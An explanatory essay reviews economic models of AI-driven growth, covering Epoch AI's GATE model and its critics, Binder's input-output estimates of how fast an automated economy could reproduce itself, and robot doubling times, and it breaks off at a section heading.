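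The model's planner knows that AI will eventually be able to do everything, but real investors do not. The planner also has no rivals and counts every benefit to the world, whereas a company captures only part of the benefit of its research, because rivals copy it and customers benefit from lower prices. The planner can also redirect the whole world's resources at once. The world saves about 27 per cent of its output, so AI investment of $25 trillion would take almost all of those savings. At the model's default values, replacing worn-out ordinary capital already costs about $29 trillion a year. A planner can cut consumption or let roads and houses deteriorate, but in a market the competition for savings would raise interest rates and make many AI projects unprofitable. The model omits this effect because it has no interest rates.

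Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the model more realistic. The first, the research wedge, reduces the return on research to represent benefits that go to other firms. Potlogea and Ho set it to 10, which divides research spending by 10 in the planner's calculations, and find that initial investment barely changes. One reason is that the exponent on research spending is only 0.14, so dividing spending by 10 lowers the perceived return by just 28 per cent, whereas a company that captured a tenth of the benefits would see its return fall by 90 per cent. However, Epoch AI calls the addition conservative in its documentation, because the wedge also reduces the benefit to society, which real spillovers do not.

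The second addition makes the planner uncertain about how much AI will be able to do. Potlogea and Ho assume a 50 per cent chance that automation stops at 30 per cent of tasks and a 50 per cent chance that it reaches all of them. The planner cannot tell which is true until the largest training run is big enough to automate more than 30 per cent. Together, this uncertainty and the research wedge reduce initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output. That is still over $16 trillion a year, so the two additions explain only a small part of the gap.

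The third addition prevents displaced people from moving to other tasks, which tightens the bottleneck in the work that AI cannot do. With all three additions, the world economy grows by 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare this to the fastest growth that East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still exceeds 30 per cent a year around the point of full automation.

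Potlogea and Ho suggest several other reasons for the remaining gap. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, doubt that robots will be cheap, or follow each other. They may also see faults in the model. Potlogea and Ho still treat the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do. This evidence is weak because none of the additions to the model limits how much of the world's savings can go into AI, and because the model assumes that full automation is possible, which is what investors are most unsure about.

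### Outside reviews

In a review that Epoch AI commissioned, the economist Ben Golub praises the model for separating hardware from software progress, and says he knows of no earlier economic model that does so. He objects to the idea that an economy can accumulate AI labour. In his view, it accumulates algorithms and specialised machines, which can start and stop AI workers as needed. *GATE* describes accumulated labour as a metaphor, chosen for its simplicity and to emphasise that AI may eventually replace every kind of human work. The equations accumulate compute in either case, so the dispute has little effect on the results.

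Golub's more important concern is that the model uses a single fixed number for how well one task substitutes for another, although AI that begins by assisting experienced workers may later replace or supervise them. He thinks this shift could change many of the model's predictions. *GATE* acknowledges the simplification. Potlogea and Ho report that making tasks harder to substitute for each other usually doesn't prevent fast growth, but they test different fixed values, not a value that changes as AI improves.

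Golub also asks for the model to include taxes, subsidies and other market distortions. He notes that with complete markets, companies would make the same choices as the planner, except where they fail to capture the benefits of research. But companies could also invest more than the planner if they race for a dominant position or ignore the risks AI creates for everyone else. The research wedge covers only underinvestment. Epoch AI names market competition as a priority for later versions. Golub also says the choice of formula for adjustment costs needs more explanation.

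The economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss the model in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). They put the chance of 23 per cent world growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand, since it would require rapid increases even in mining, cleaning and housing. When Benzell tried the most pessimistic settings the online version allowed, the model still showed growth of 10 per cent in 2030. He argues that a useful planning tool should at least be able to produce a scenario in which AI does not transform growth.

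Benzell also points out that the planner never trains the same system twice, whereas competing companies do. He would divide the training figures by five to account for the five leading developers. Because automation depends on the logarithm of compute, this lowers the share of tasks AI can do by at most 11 percentage points at any given time. He accepts that this adjustment might delay growth by only a year.

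*GATE* has also been criticised as too cautious. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, says that it effectively ignores AI that works faster or better than people. In the model, training is valuable mainly because it automates more human tasks, so further training has little use once AI can do them all. He asks whether AI could speed up the construction of chip factories, and reports that even the fast scenario on the website is slower than what he considers most likely. Potlogea and Ho cite the criticism from both directions as a reason to avoid great confidence in either very fast or ordinary growth. They also warn that adding obstacles to the model until its results look reasonable would only make those results reflect its builders' expectations.

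The model's lack of legal and social obstacles is harder to defend. *On Not Feeling the AGI* argues that leaving them out makes the model least useful for the most practical question, what to expect if AI does not take off suddenly. The $25 trillion of investment did not happen in 2025, so growth below 23 per cent in 2027 will not by itself show that the rest of the model is wrong.

### Can an adjustment cost replace a building lag?

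*GATE* uses its adjustment cost instead of a building lag, a substitution that can work well under steady growth. With a fixed lag τ, today's spending is exp(gτ) times the value of the capital that arrives today, because spending has grown at rate g since investors ordered that capital. With an adjustment cost, spending also exceeds the value of new capital, because prices are higher. Setting the two ratios of spending to new capital equal gives the lag that would slow growth as much as the default adjustment cost does.

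| Growth of the compute stock, continuous rate a year | Equivalent lag without depreciation | Equivalent lag with 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 100% | 2.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 200% | 1.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 400% | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |

With depreciation included, the adjustment cost slows growth as much as a two-year lag only when compute grows by 200 per cent a year. At lower growth rates, it slows growth more than the factory construction times on which Epoch AI based it, partly because it makes replacing hardware so expensive. At higher rates it slows growth less, because investors can always get compute sooner by paying enough.

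The adjustment cost and a two-year lag differ much more in their effects when investment changes suddenly, as it does at the start of the simulation. Epoch AI's starting figure for compute investment is $200 billion a year. If that jumps to $11 trillion, a tenth of world output, the adjustment cost absorbs most of the money, but the flow of new compute still increases about fourfold at once. With a two-year lag, investment at the beginning of 2025 would add no compute before 2027, however large it was. The planner could still improve algorithms or use more of the existing compute for training, but much of the growth that the default simulation shows in 2027 would probably come later.

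An adjustment cost and a lag also have different effects after a boom. An adjustment cost uses up resources permanently, so if buyers pay ten times the normal price, nine-tenths of their spending never becomes compute. With a lag, all the spending eventually produces data centres, so compute keeps growing for a while after investors stop ordering. In *GATE*, by contrast, the stock of compute would start shrinking by 30 per cent a year as soon as spending stopped.

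A model of the first few years of a boom, or of what follows a crash, therefore needs both a fixed minimum building time and an extra cost for expanding quickly. Epoch AI acknowledges that its adjustment costs may not capture limits on electricity, chip manufacturing and other infrastructure, and suggests modelling them separately.

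## Binder's input-output model of maximum growth

*GATE* and the other automation models treat ordinary capital as a single good, so a dollar of it can be a steel mill or a warehouse as needed. An input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other industry to produce its output, distinguishes between them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses such tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own factories, machines and power stations. He finds that it could double in about a year with present production methods.

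Binder's model measures the doubling of physical output, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does not convert this into GDP, because prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful. The model assumes that AI can already do the work and estimates how fast the equipment could multiply.

### The balanced-growth equation

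Binder combines the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output analysis with the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand when it produces all its own inputs. Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, in the same period as von Neumann's work. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

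Let x be a list of every industry's yearly output in dollars. Three tables, or matrices, describe what production requires:

- A gives current inputs. Its entry for steel and cars is the dollars of steel that go into each dollar of cars.
- B gives capital. Its entry for lathes and cars is the dollars' worth of lathes that a carmaker must own for each dollar of cars it makes a year.
- D gives depreciation, the dollars of each good needed every year to replace worn-out capital, again per dollar of output.

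Everything the economy produces goes to one of four uses:

x = Ax + Dx + B·dx/dt + c

The term B·dx/dt is new capital. If carmakers plan to expand yearly output by $1 billion, they need extra lathes and buildings in proportion to that increase. Consumption is c, and the model has no foreign trade.

To find the maximum growth rate, set consumption to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate g, so that x(t) = v·exp(gt). The list v gives the relative sizes of the industries. Substituting this into the equation gives

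(I − A − D)v = gBv

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. The left side is what remains of each good after industries have met their current needs and replaced worn-out capital. The right side is the new capital they need in order to grow at rate g. A theorem by Perron and Frobenius guarantees a single highest g that requires no industry to have negative output, along with the mix of industries v that can sustain it. Goods that no industry needs, such as haircuts, drop out of the mix.

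### An example with two sectors

Suppose an economy makes only machines and compute, with these invented requirements.

| Needed per dollar of yearly output | Machine sector | Compute sector |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, as current inputs | $0.30 | $0.10 |
| Compute, as a current input | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Machines, as capital | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Machines, to replace worn-out capital each year | $0.08 | $0.50 |

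Nobody stores compute, so the economy must produce exactly as much compute as it uses. To make $100 of machines a year, the machine sector needs $10 of compute. The compute sector uses a fifth of its own output, so total compute output must be $12.50 a year.

Of the $100 of machines, the machine sector uses $30 as inputs and the compute sector $1.25. Replacing worn-out capital takes another $14.25, which leaves $54.50 of machines for expansion. The machine sector owns $100 of capital and the compute sector $37.50, a total of $137.50. The economy therefore grows at 54.5/137.5, or about 0.40 a year, and doubles every 21 months.

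Each sector's capital requirement affects growth in proportion to the sector's weight in the growing economy. Growth would fall to 0.31 if the compute sector needed twice as much capital per dollar of output, and to 0.23 if the machine sector did.

The growth rate g is also the interest rate, and it changes prices. Tying up capital that could be growing by 40 per cent a year is expensive, and compute requires a lot of capital. For both sectors to earn the same return, the price of compute relative to machines would have to rise to 2.2 times its starting level. Today's dollar values are therefore a poor guide to costs in such an economy, although the growth rate does not depend on them.

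Building lags enter through the capital term. If new capital takes τ years to come into use, builders must start today on the capital for an economy that will be exp(gτ) times as large. With a separate lag for each good, the condition becomes

(I − A − D)v = g·exp(gT)·Bv

T is the diagonal matrix of lags. With a single good, the equation reduces to the one-sector formula g = a·exp(−gτ). Since g now appears inside the capital requirement, one solves the equation by repeated guessing. In the example with a half-year lag on new capital only, a first guess of 0.396 raises the capital requirement by 22 per cent, which lowers growth to 0.325. This lower rate raises the requirement by less, which gives 0.337, and the next step gives 0.335. Growth is therefore about 0.34 a year, a doubling time of just over two years. If replacement machines also took half a year, growth would be 0.32.

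### The US economy as a machine for copying itself

The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and Binder uses 398 of them. He builds the capital matrix from government statistics on the equipment and structures that industries own. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and structures 2 to 4 per cent. He adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants to the $27 trillion of private capital, because private industry could not run without them.

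If labour were free, Binder's model economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply that the United States produces 0.29 dollars of output a year per dollar of capital, about half Binder's rate. The figures differ because Erdil and Besiroglu count $70 trillion of capital, about twice as much as Binder, and because his economy stops making most consumer goods and services. The real economy grows far more slowly than either figure because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and extra factories would lack workers.

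Much equipment also stands idle at night and at weekends. Binder uses Census surveys of factories to recalculate the growth rate for plants that run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance. Each dollar of capital then produces more, and the growth rate with free labour rises to 0.85. If every plant ran 168 hours a week without stopping, the rate would be 1.38. He expects a robot economy's growth rate to fall between these two.

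Industrial countries give broadly similar results. Binder repeats the calculation with free labour and present operating hours for 18 countries, using coarser tables with 45 sectors. The rates run from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, and average 0.54 once he excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom. Multinationals inflate Ireland's measured output by shifting profits there, and the British capital data appear faulty. The US rate in these tables is 0.54 rather than 0.61. Binder thinks the coarser tables lower it because they average industries that need little capital with industries that need a lot. Merging industries can therefore change the result by a tenth or more, which matters for the argument about chips.

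The fastest-growing economy looks nothing like the present one. The table gives shares of output after Binder has added the cost of replacing workers.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
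| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The growth rate applies only to an economy that already has this mix. How long the present economy would take to reach that mix is a separate calculation.

Consumer services barely feature in the model, so whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters hardly matters. Some industrial tasks might also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, displaced workers could move into that work, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, that would take about five years, provided that the displaced workers can do the remaining tasks.

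### What replaces the workers

Binder adds two industries to the 398, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. A physical job needs both a robot and compute, and an office job needs only compute.

A robot body costs $30,000 in the central case. It works almost without a break, so it does the job of about four full-time workers, each of whom costs $70,000 a year. Every dollar of yearly physical labour therefore requires about 10 cents of robot capital. Binder puts the cost of today's humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the central case assumes mass production at prices closer to those of cars.

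The data-centre industry owns servers with eight H100 chips. A server costs $275,000, and its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking brings the total to $425,000. Semiconductors make up about 49 per cent of this capital, electrical equipment 10 per cent, and construction and machinery 7 per cent each. At $2.50 per chip-hour and 80 per cent use, the server earns about $140,000 a year, so the industry owns about $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly revenue. The industry spends 45 per cent of that revenue on current inputs such as real estate and computer services, including 3.8 per cent on electricity.

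The number of workers each server replaces again depends on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one worker takes an average of 0.23 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The server performs 30 × 10¹⁵, enough to replace 130 workers. That comes to about $3,300 of data-centre capital per worker, or 5 cents per dollar of yearly pay.

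Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an AI worker at $15,000, compared with Binder's $3,300. On Binder's numbers, running one brain-equivalent without a break costs about $14,000. He divides that cost among the roughly four human workers it could replace, since people spend much of their time asleep or at home. The $14,000 and $15,000 figures are close because both rely on Carlsmith.

There are good reasons to doubt that a server replaces 130 workers. Binder counts operations on eight-bit numbers, which chips perform faster than more precise arithmetic. By *GATE*'s figure for the H100, eight of the chips are only a quarter as fast as Binder's server, so they would replace 33 workers. Software also rarely keeps a chip at its top speed.

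The brain estimate is the larger uncertainty, since Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If that range extends as far above the central value as below it, an AI worker could need 100 times as much compute, and a server would replace only 1.3 workers. Renting the server would cost a firm $140,000 a year and replace $91,000 of labour, so the firm would keep its staff. *GATE* allows for a similarly large compute requirement, since its hardest task takes about 140 times the compute of Binder's average worker.

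Replacing workers at the central costs lowers the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.56 at present operating hours, and from 0.85 to 0.79 in the emergency case. Binder also tests a case in which robot bodies cost ten times as much and workers need ten times as much compute, which lowers growth to 0.33 at present hours and 0.46 in the emergency case. Binder's later essay claims that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, but that is hard to reconcile with a fall of about 40 per cent from the rates at central costs.

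Binder reports no result for a hundredfold increase, but his numbers can be extended to estimate one. The inverse of the growth rate is the number of years the economy needs to produce a second copy of its capital at constant output. At present hours it is 1.64 years with free labour, 1.79 with central costs and 3.03 with tenfold costs, so it rises by about 0.14 years for each multiple of the central cost. Suppose half of this rise comes from compute. If AI workers needed 100 times as much compute and robots cost the same, growth would be roughly 0.12 a year and the economy would double every six years. Replying to a reader under the name djbinder, Binder accepts that thousandfold compute costs could slow growth considerably. He does not expect such costs to last, because the cost of running AI is falling quickly.

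### From 0.79 to 0.32

Binder then adds three more obstacles: more expensive raw materials, building lags and consumption. The table shows annual growth as he adds each in turn.

| Added assumption | Present hours | Emergency hours | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and compute | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining needs twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
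| Building lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These are continuous rates, so at 0.59 a year output is 80 per cent larger after 12 months. The doubling time is 1.2 years before consumption and 2.2 years after it.

Metals are a minor problem. Copper is the most difficult of the bulk metals because miners have already used the richest ores. Binder estimates that a tonne of copper would need twice as much mining capital as today if the economy were five times its present size. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron, which matters much more to a growing economy, is plentiful. Realistic cost increases across all metals reduce growth by only about 0.02.

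Oil is harder to replace. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Building a second copy of the present economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Reaching five times the present size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than the recoverable supply. After one or two doublings, the economy has to run mainly on something other than oil. Coal would last, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate.

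The doubling of mining capital in the table is meant to cover the switch away from fossil fuels, but it looks too small. When Binder models a fully electric economy directly, using equipment costs projected for 2030, growth in the emergency case is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.70 in the table at the same stage. Applying the same lags reduces these rates to about 0.44 and 0.40. Consumption lowers them further, to between 0.20 and 0.23, which makes the doubling time three to three and a half years instead of 2.2. Growth with solar power would be slower still if the economy built enough storage for long cloudy periods. The 0.59 figure therefore fits the first doubling or two better than later ones.

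Binder assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because builders add materials throughout a project, a six-month average lag corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Longer lags slow growth without stopping it. If the average lag were two years for structures (four years of construction) and six months for equipment, growth in the emergency case would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, before any increase in mining costs. Queues for turbines and grid connections can be longer, but they reflect a shortage of capacity to make and install the equipment, and an economy with the right mix of industries would have enough capacity.

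Consumption has the largest effect and the weakest evidence. Binder uses a standard formula for how much a patient planner would reinvest:

growth = (g − ρ)/η

Here g is the maximum growth rate, ρ (rho) is the yearly discount on the future and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder's results match a discount of 10 per cent and an η of 1.5. That discount is high for a planner, but he argues that a period of very fast growth could carry a real risk of catastrophe, which would make saving less attractive. With a discount near zero, growth would be 0.39 instead of 0.32.

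Rivalry could push saving up. If two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce twice as much as the second after two years. Binder regards reinvesting half as a conservative assumption and gives a doubling time of 20 months for that case. This is a growth rate of 0.42 a year, about half the maximum before mining costs and lags, so it is more optimistic than the last row of the table.

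Binder assumes an automated economy, and all of these are growth rates it could reach. Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum and commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables contain no information about whether AI and robots will be able to run a steel mill. They are, however, strong evidence against the narrower claim that factories and machines take too long to reproduce for a fully automated economy to grow much faster than today's.

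### Letting production methods change

The 2017 tables describe methods that firms chose when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In an automated economy, labour is cheap and capital is valuable because it could be doubling every year. In the third part of his series, Binder lets industries adapt to these conditions using existing or past technology. His central estimate for the maximum growth rate then rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months.

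Binder first gives each industry its own lags, set to the shortest anyone has demonstrated, with no time for permits. This gives growth of 0.68 in the emergency case, without higher mining costs. The adaptation he trusts most is removing what exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments, drivers' cabs and factory car parks. That alone brings growth to 0.88.

Three further changes are less certain. AI managers could bring ordinary factories closer to the best ones in their industry. Firms could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a 30-year lifespan has little value in an economy that doubles every year and so grows a billionfold in that time. And industries could use more workers and fewer machines, because robot labour now costs about 8 per cent of a human wage. With all three, the rate reaches 1.28, or 1.41 if engineers can cut capital as far as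 Binder thinks possible.

He then looks for cheaper methods in older input-output tables, which go back to 1947. The maximum growth rate that these tables imply has more than halved since then, because industry spent seven decades replacing workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill that employed 50 people could be cheaper for a robot economy than a 2017 mill with five people and far more equipment. Binder finds 97 industries whose products are comparable across at least some of the years, and a computer program picks the cheapest method for each. Growth is 1.12 when he uses only the most reliable comparisons and removes offices and the like. It is between 1.69 and 1.84 when he uses all the comparisons and makes most of the other changes.

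The lower end of the range is much better supported than the upper end. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, guessed the limits on cheaper equipment component by component, without measurements. The estimates of how far labour can replace machinery come from small changes in wages, but Binder applies them to a fall of more than 90 per cent. He also doesn't recalculate the effect of resource depletion, although faster growth would exhaust cheap oil sooner. Lags take a larger share of any gain at these speeds, so the result depends more on the assumptions that permits take no time and that robots build as fast as anyone ever has.

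### Whether advanced chips are the real bottleneck

Binder's capital data are much coarser than the input data. They cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives each of the 398 detailed industries the capital requirement of its broad industry. In the model, a factory for advanced chips therefore has the same ratio of capital to output as the rest of electronics. Critics suspect that this average hides the true bottleneck. The data, from 2017, also describe plants in the United States, whereas TSMC, the leading maker of AI chips, does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan.

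Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) puts the cost of a single advanced chip plant at more than $10 billion, and TSMC's capital spending at 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue. In steady growth, the ratio of capital to revenue equals the share of revenue invested divided by the sum of the growth and depreciation rates. If both rates are 20 per cent, TSMC needs between $0.75 and $1.25 of capital per dollar of yearly revenue, well below the $3 in Binder's data-centre industry. The true physical requirement is somewhat higher, because TSMC's prices include a large profit. But even a severalfold error would have a limited effect on the model's results, because data centres are 0.5 per cent of output, chips are half of their capital, and growth continues even if all robots and compute cost ten times as much.

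The stronger objection concerns how fast production must grow. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, production of advanced chips and of every tool that makes them has to rise by 80 per cent annually. Replying as djbinder, Binder argues that a sector can make up for long lead times by building more in advance. With an average wait of two years, chipmakers would have to start today on plants for an economy 3.3 times as large. This is affordable if chipmaking is a small part of the economy. He adds that he has not studied the question in detail and could be missing a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

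However, money may not be enough. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* points out that only one company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tonnes. A new plant must also raise its yield, the percentage of chips that work. Thousands of process steps interact in ways that nobody fully understands, so engineers must run real wafers to find out what goes wrong. Better analysis by AI would reduce the number of trials but not eliminate the need for them. *Three types of intelligence explosion* ranks chip production as the slowest of the feedback loops in AI development because it depends on new factories.

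An input-output table has no entry for such know-how. It assumes that anyone who buys twice the inputs gets twice the output. The third part of Binder's series partly addresses the objection by giving chip plants a separate start-up delay and wafers a three-month production time, but it also assumes that AI cuts such delays to about a third.

If advanced chips fell behind, the economy could make more chips with older equipment, which is easier to expand. Those chips need more electricity and materials for the same compute, so the result would resemble Binder's case with higher compute costs. Growth would slow considerably, to 0.46 with tenfold costs for robots and compute, but would still be faster than in an ordinary economy. The bottleneck becomes serious if AI workers need far more compute than Carlsmith's central estimate, because chipmaking is then no longer a small part of the economy.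 A good test would be to add advanced chip plants and lithography machines to the model as separate industries, each with its own capital, lag and limit on how fast it can expand.

### The doubling time of robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give another well-known estimate of about a year in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough. They use two methods to estimate how long a population of robots and other automated machinery would take to double with present physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

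One estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it uses. If the new capital were put to work as it arrived, the doubling time would be 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and settle on a doubling time of a year or less. They expect the gains from running factories around the clock to outweigh the cost of the robots that replace human workers.

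The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive would earn $240,000, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 price is based on the manufacturer spreading the cost of the factory over many years. If the factory has to pay for itself within one year, it adds about ten times as much to the price of each robot. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive, if it were possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one to two years for these reasons, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the office staff whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

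This agreement with Binder adds little confidence, because Davidson and Hadshar credit the first method to Constantin Arnscheidt and Binder, and they give less weight to the second. They put the doubling time on the order of a year in the main text, but "on the order of a few years" at the end of the appendix. They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled in number about every two years while demand was strong. Those industries could draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy cannot do.

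Binder holds technology fixed, whereas Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as factories gain experience and robots become cheaper. Based on other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the cost of a robot halved. They infer that the growth rate would then double, and that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days.

The inference holds only if building takes no time. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the cost of a robot halves after every three doublings. After nine doublings, robots would cost an eighth as much. Their number would then double every six and a half weeks if there were no lags, but only every 15 weeks with a half-year building lag.

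## Binder's model of the transition to rapid growth

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only if it already produces goods in the right proportions, and the US economy is far from that mix. Matching the mix in Binder's fastest-growing economy, with total output unchanged, would require US machinery output to rise about 16-fold, primary metals 11-fold and construction fourfold. Most existing buildings and plants serve consumers, and those such as shopping centres cannot be used to make steel.

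The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the transition would take. Binder finds that if AI and robots could do all work tomorrow, US electricity production would double in about four years and again in another two.

### A small automated sector that feeds itself

Binder starts with a simple case. Investors divert a share f of the existing economy's yearly output Y into a separate sector staffed entirely by robots. This sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the maximum rate g, plus whatever the old economy adds:

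dK/dt = gK + fY

Treat Y as constant and let K start at zero. The quantity K + fY/g then grows at exactly the rate g from a starting value of fY/g, which gives

K(t) = (fY/g)·(exp(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output takes b dollars of capital, this happens when K = bY, at time

T = (1/g)·ln(1 + gb/f)

The share f appears only inside the logarithm. The table gives T in years for b = 3, roughly the US capital-output ratio.

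| Share of output diverted | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

Halving the share delays the first doubling of output by at most one doubling time of the automated sector, or 14 months when g is 0.6, because a sector with half the starting investment is one doubling behind. Cutting the share from 13 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a factor of 130, lengthens the wait from about five years to about twelve, by Binder's rounded figures. He treats 13 per cent as a rough upper limit because that is the share of US output that now goes into privately owned structures, equipment and housing.

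The seed matters so little because the sector builds most of its own capital. With 13 per cent diverted and g at 0.6, outside investment supplies only about a fifth of the capital in place when output doubles. Under the formula, later doublings take less time. The next takes only 1.8 years, because by then half the economy is already growing at the maximum rate.

This version is too optimistic in assuming that the new sector can spend its seed money on whatever it needs at today's prices. The US doesn't make nearly enough machine tools or steel for investors to suddenly spend 13 per cent of national output on them.

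### What the planner chooses

The full model therefore follows individual industries. It uses 71 of them, because the 398-industry version takes too long to solve. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and how much new capacity to build in each. In slightly simplified notation, with A, B and D standing for current inputs, capital and depreciation as before, the planner must satisfy

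x ≤ k

x ≥ Ax + Dk + B·dk/dt + c

Here x lists each industry's output, and k lists the most that each industry's installed plants can produce. The first condition limits production to existing capacity. The second requires the output of each good to cover the same four uses as in Binder's growth equation. Gross investment in any good cannot be negative, so the planner cannot turn an old warehouse back into concrete. Because the model tracks capacity separately from output, a plant can stand idle when its inputs are more useful elsewhere.

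Consumption, c, stays at today's level for each good separately, so the planner cannot cut food production to make more electric motors, however valuable the motors are. This prevents living standards from falling, though in the basic version they also do not rise.

### Why the final goal hardly matters

A planner also needs a goal. One government might want as much electricity as possible after ten years, and another as many shoes. According to the turnpike theorem, which Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow set out in 1958, both should do nearly the same thing for most of that time. They should move the economy to its fastest-growing mix, let it expand there, and turn to electricity or shoes only near the end. The theorem takes its name from the American word for a toll road, because driving out of the way to reach a fast road is worthwhile only if the journey is long.

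Suppose an economy devoted to shoes from the start grows at 0.4 a year and the fastest-growing mix grows at 0.7 (both numbers are invented). Suppose also that switching to that mix takes a year without growth, and switching back to shoes takes another. Over ten years, switching to the faster mix and back multiplies output by about 270, while staying with shoes multiplies it by about 55. Over three years, staying with shoes yields more growth, a factor of about 3.3 compared with 2.

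Binder's planner maximises the size of the economy at the end of the period, measured by the largest version of the fastest-growing mix that its capacity could support. The results therefore describe a path to lasting growth. A government that cared only about electricity in the third year might get somewhat more of it by skipping part of the shift to that mix.

### How long the first doublings take

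In Binder's model, industries grow at such different speeds that the economy has no single doubling date. Machinery and primary metals double within months because they start very small compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries. They are already large, so redirecting resources to them expands them less, and each dollar of their output requires a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities to measure the size of the economy because every other industry needs energy. Compute could grow much faster than this measure if data centres took a rising share of the power.

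| | Free labour | With the cost of robots and compute | Same costs, plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum growth rate, per year | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Years until utilities double | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Years until they quadruple | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Years until they reach eight times today's output | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| Doubling time at the maximum rate, in years | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

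Having to pay for robots and compute adds only about two months to the first doubling. The second doubling takes 1.4 to 1.9 years, which is less than half as long as the first in two of the three cases. It is faster because by then the economy has built the machinery, metal and construction plants it lacked. The third doubling takes about as long as a doubling at the maximum rate.

Longer operating hours help the transition even more than they help long-run growth, because existing plants produce more from the first day. They cut the time to the first doubling by 44 per cent and raise the maximum growth rate by about a third. In the data behind *The AI Industrial Explosion*, utilities run at 73 per cent of capacity, so running every power station at full capacity would supply 37 per cent more energy without new construction. Some of that gain may be hard to obtain, because grids need much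 of the spare capacity for hours of peak demand.

Robots are not the bottleneck. In the round-the-clock case, their number passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with a separate study by Epoch AI, which estimated from the supply of components that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged sharply. The two paths are broadly similar for the first few years, but because Epoch AI's estimate depends on that surge, the match shows that Binder's early numbers are feasible rather than likely.

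### How building lags stretch the transition

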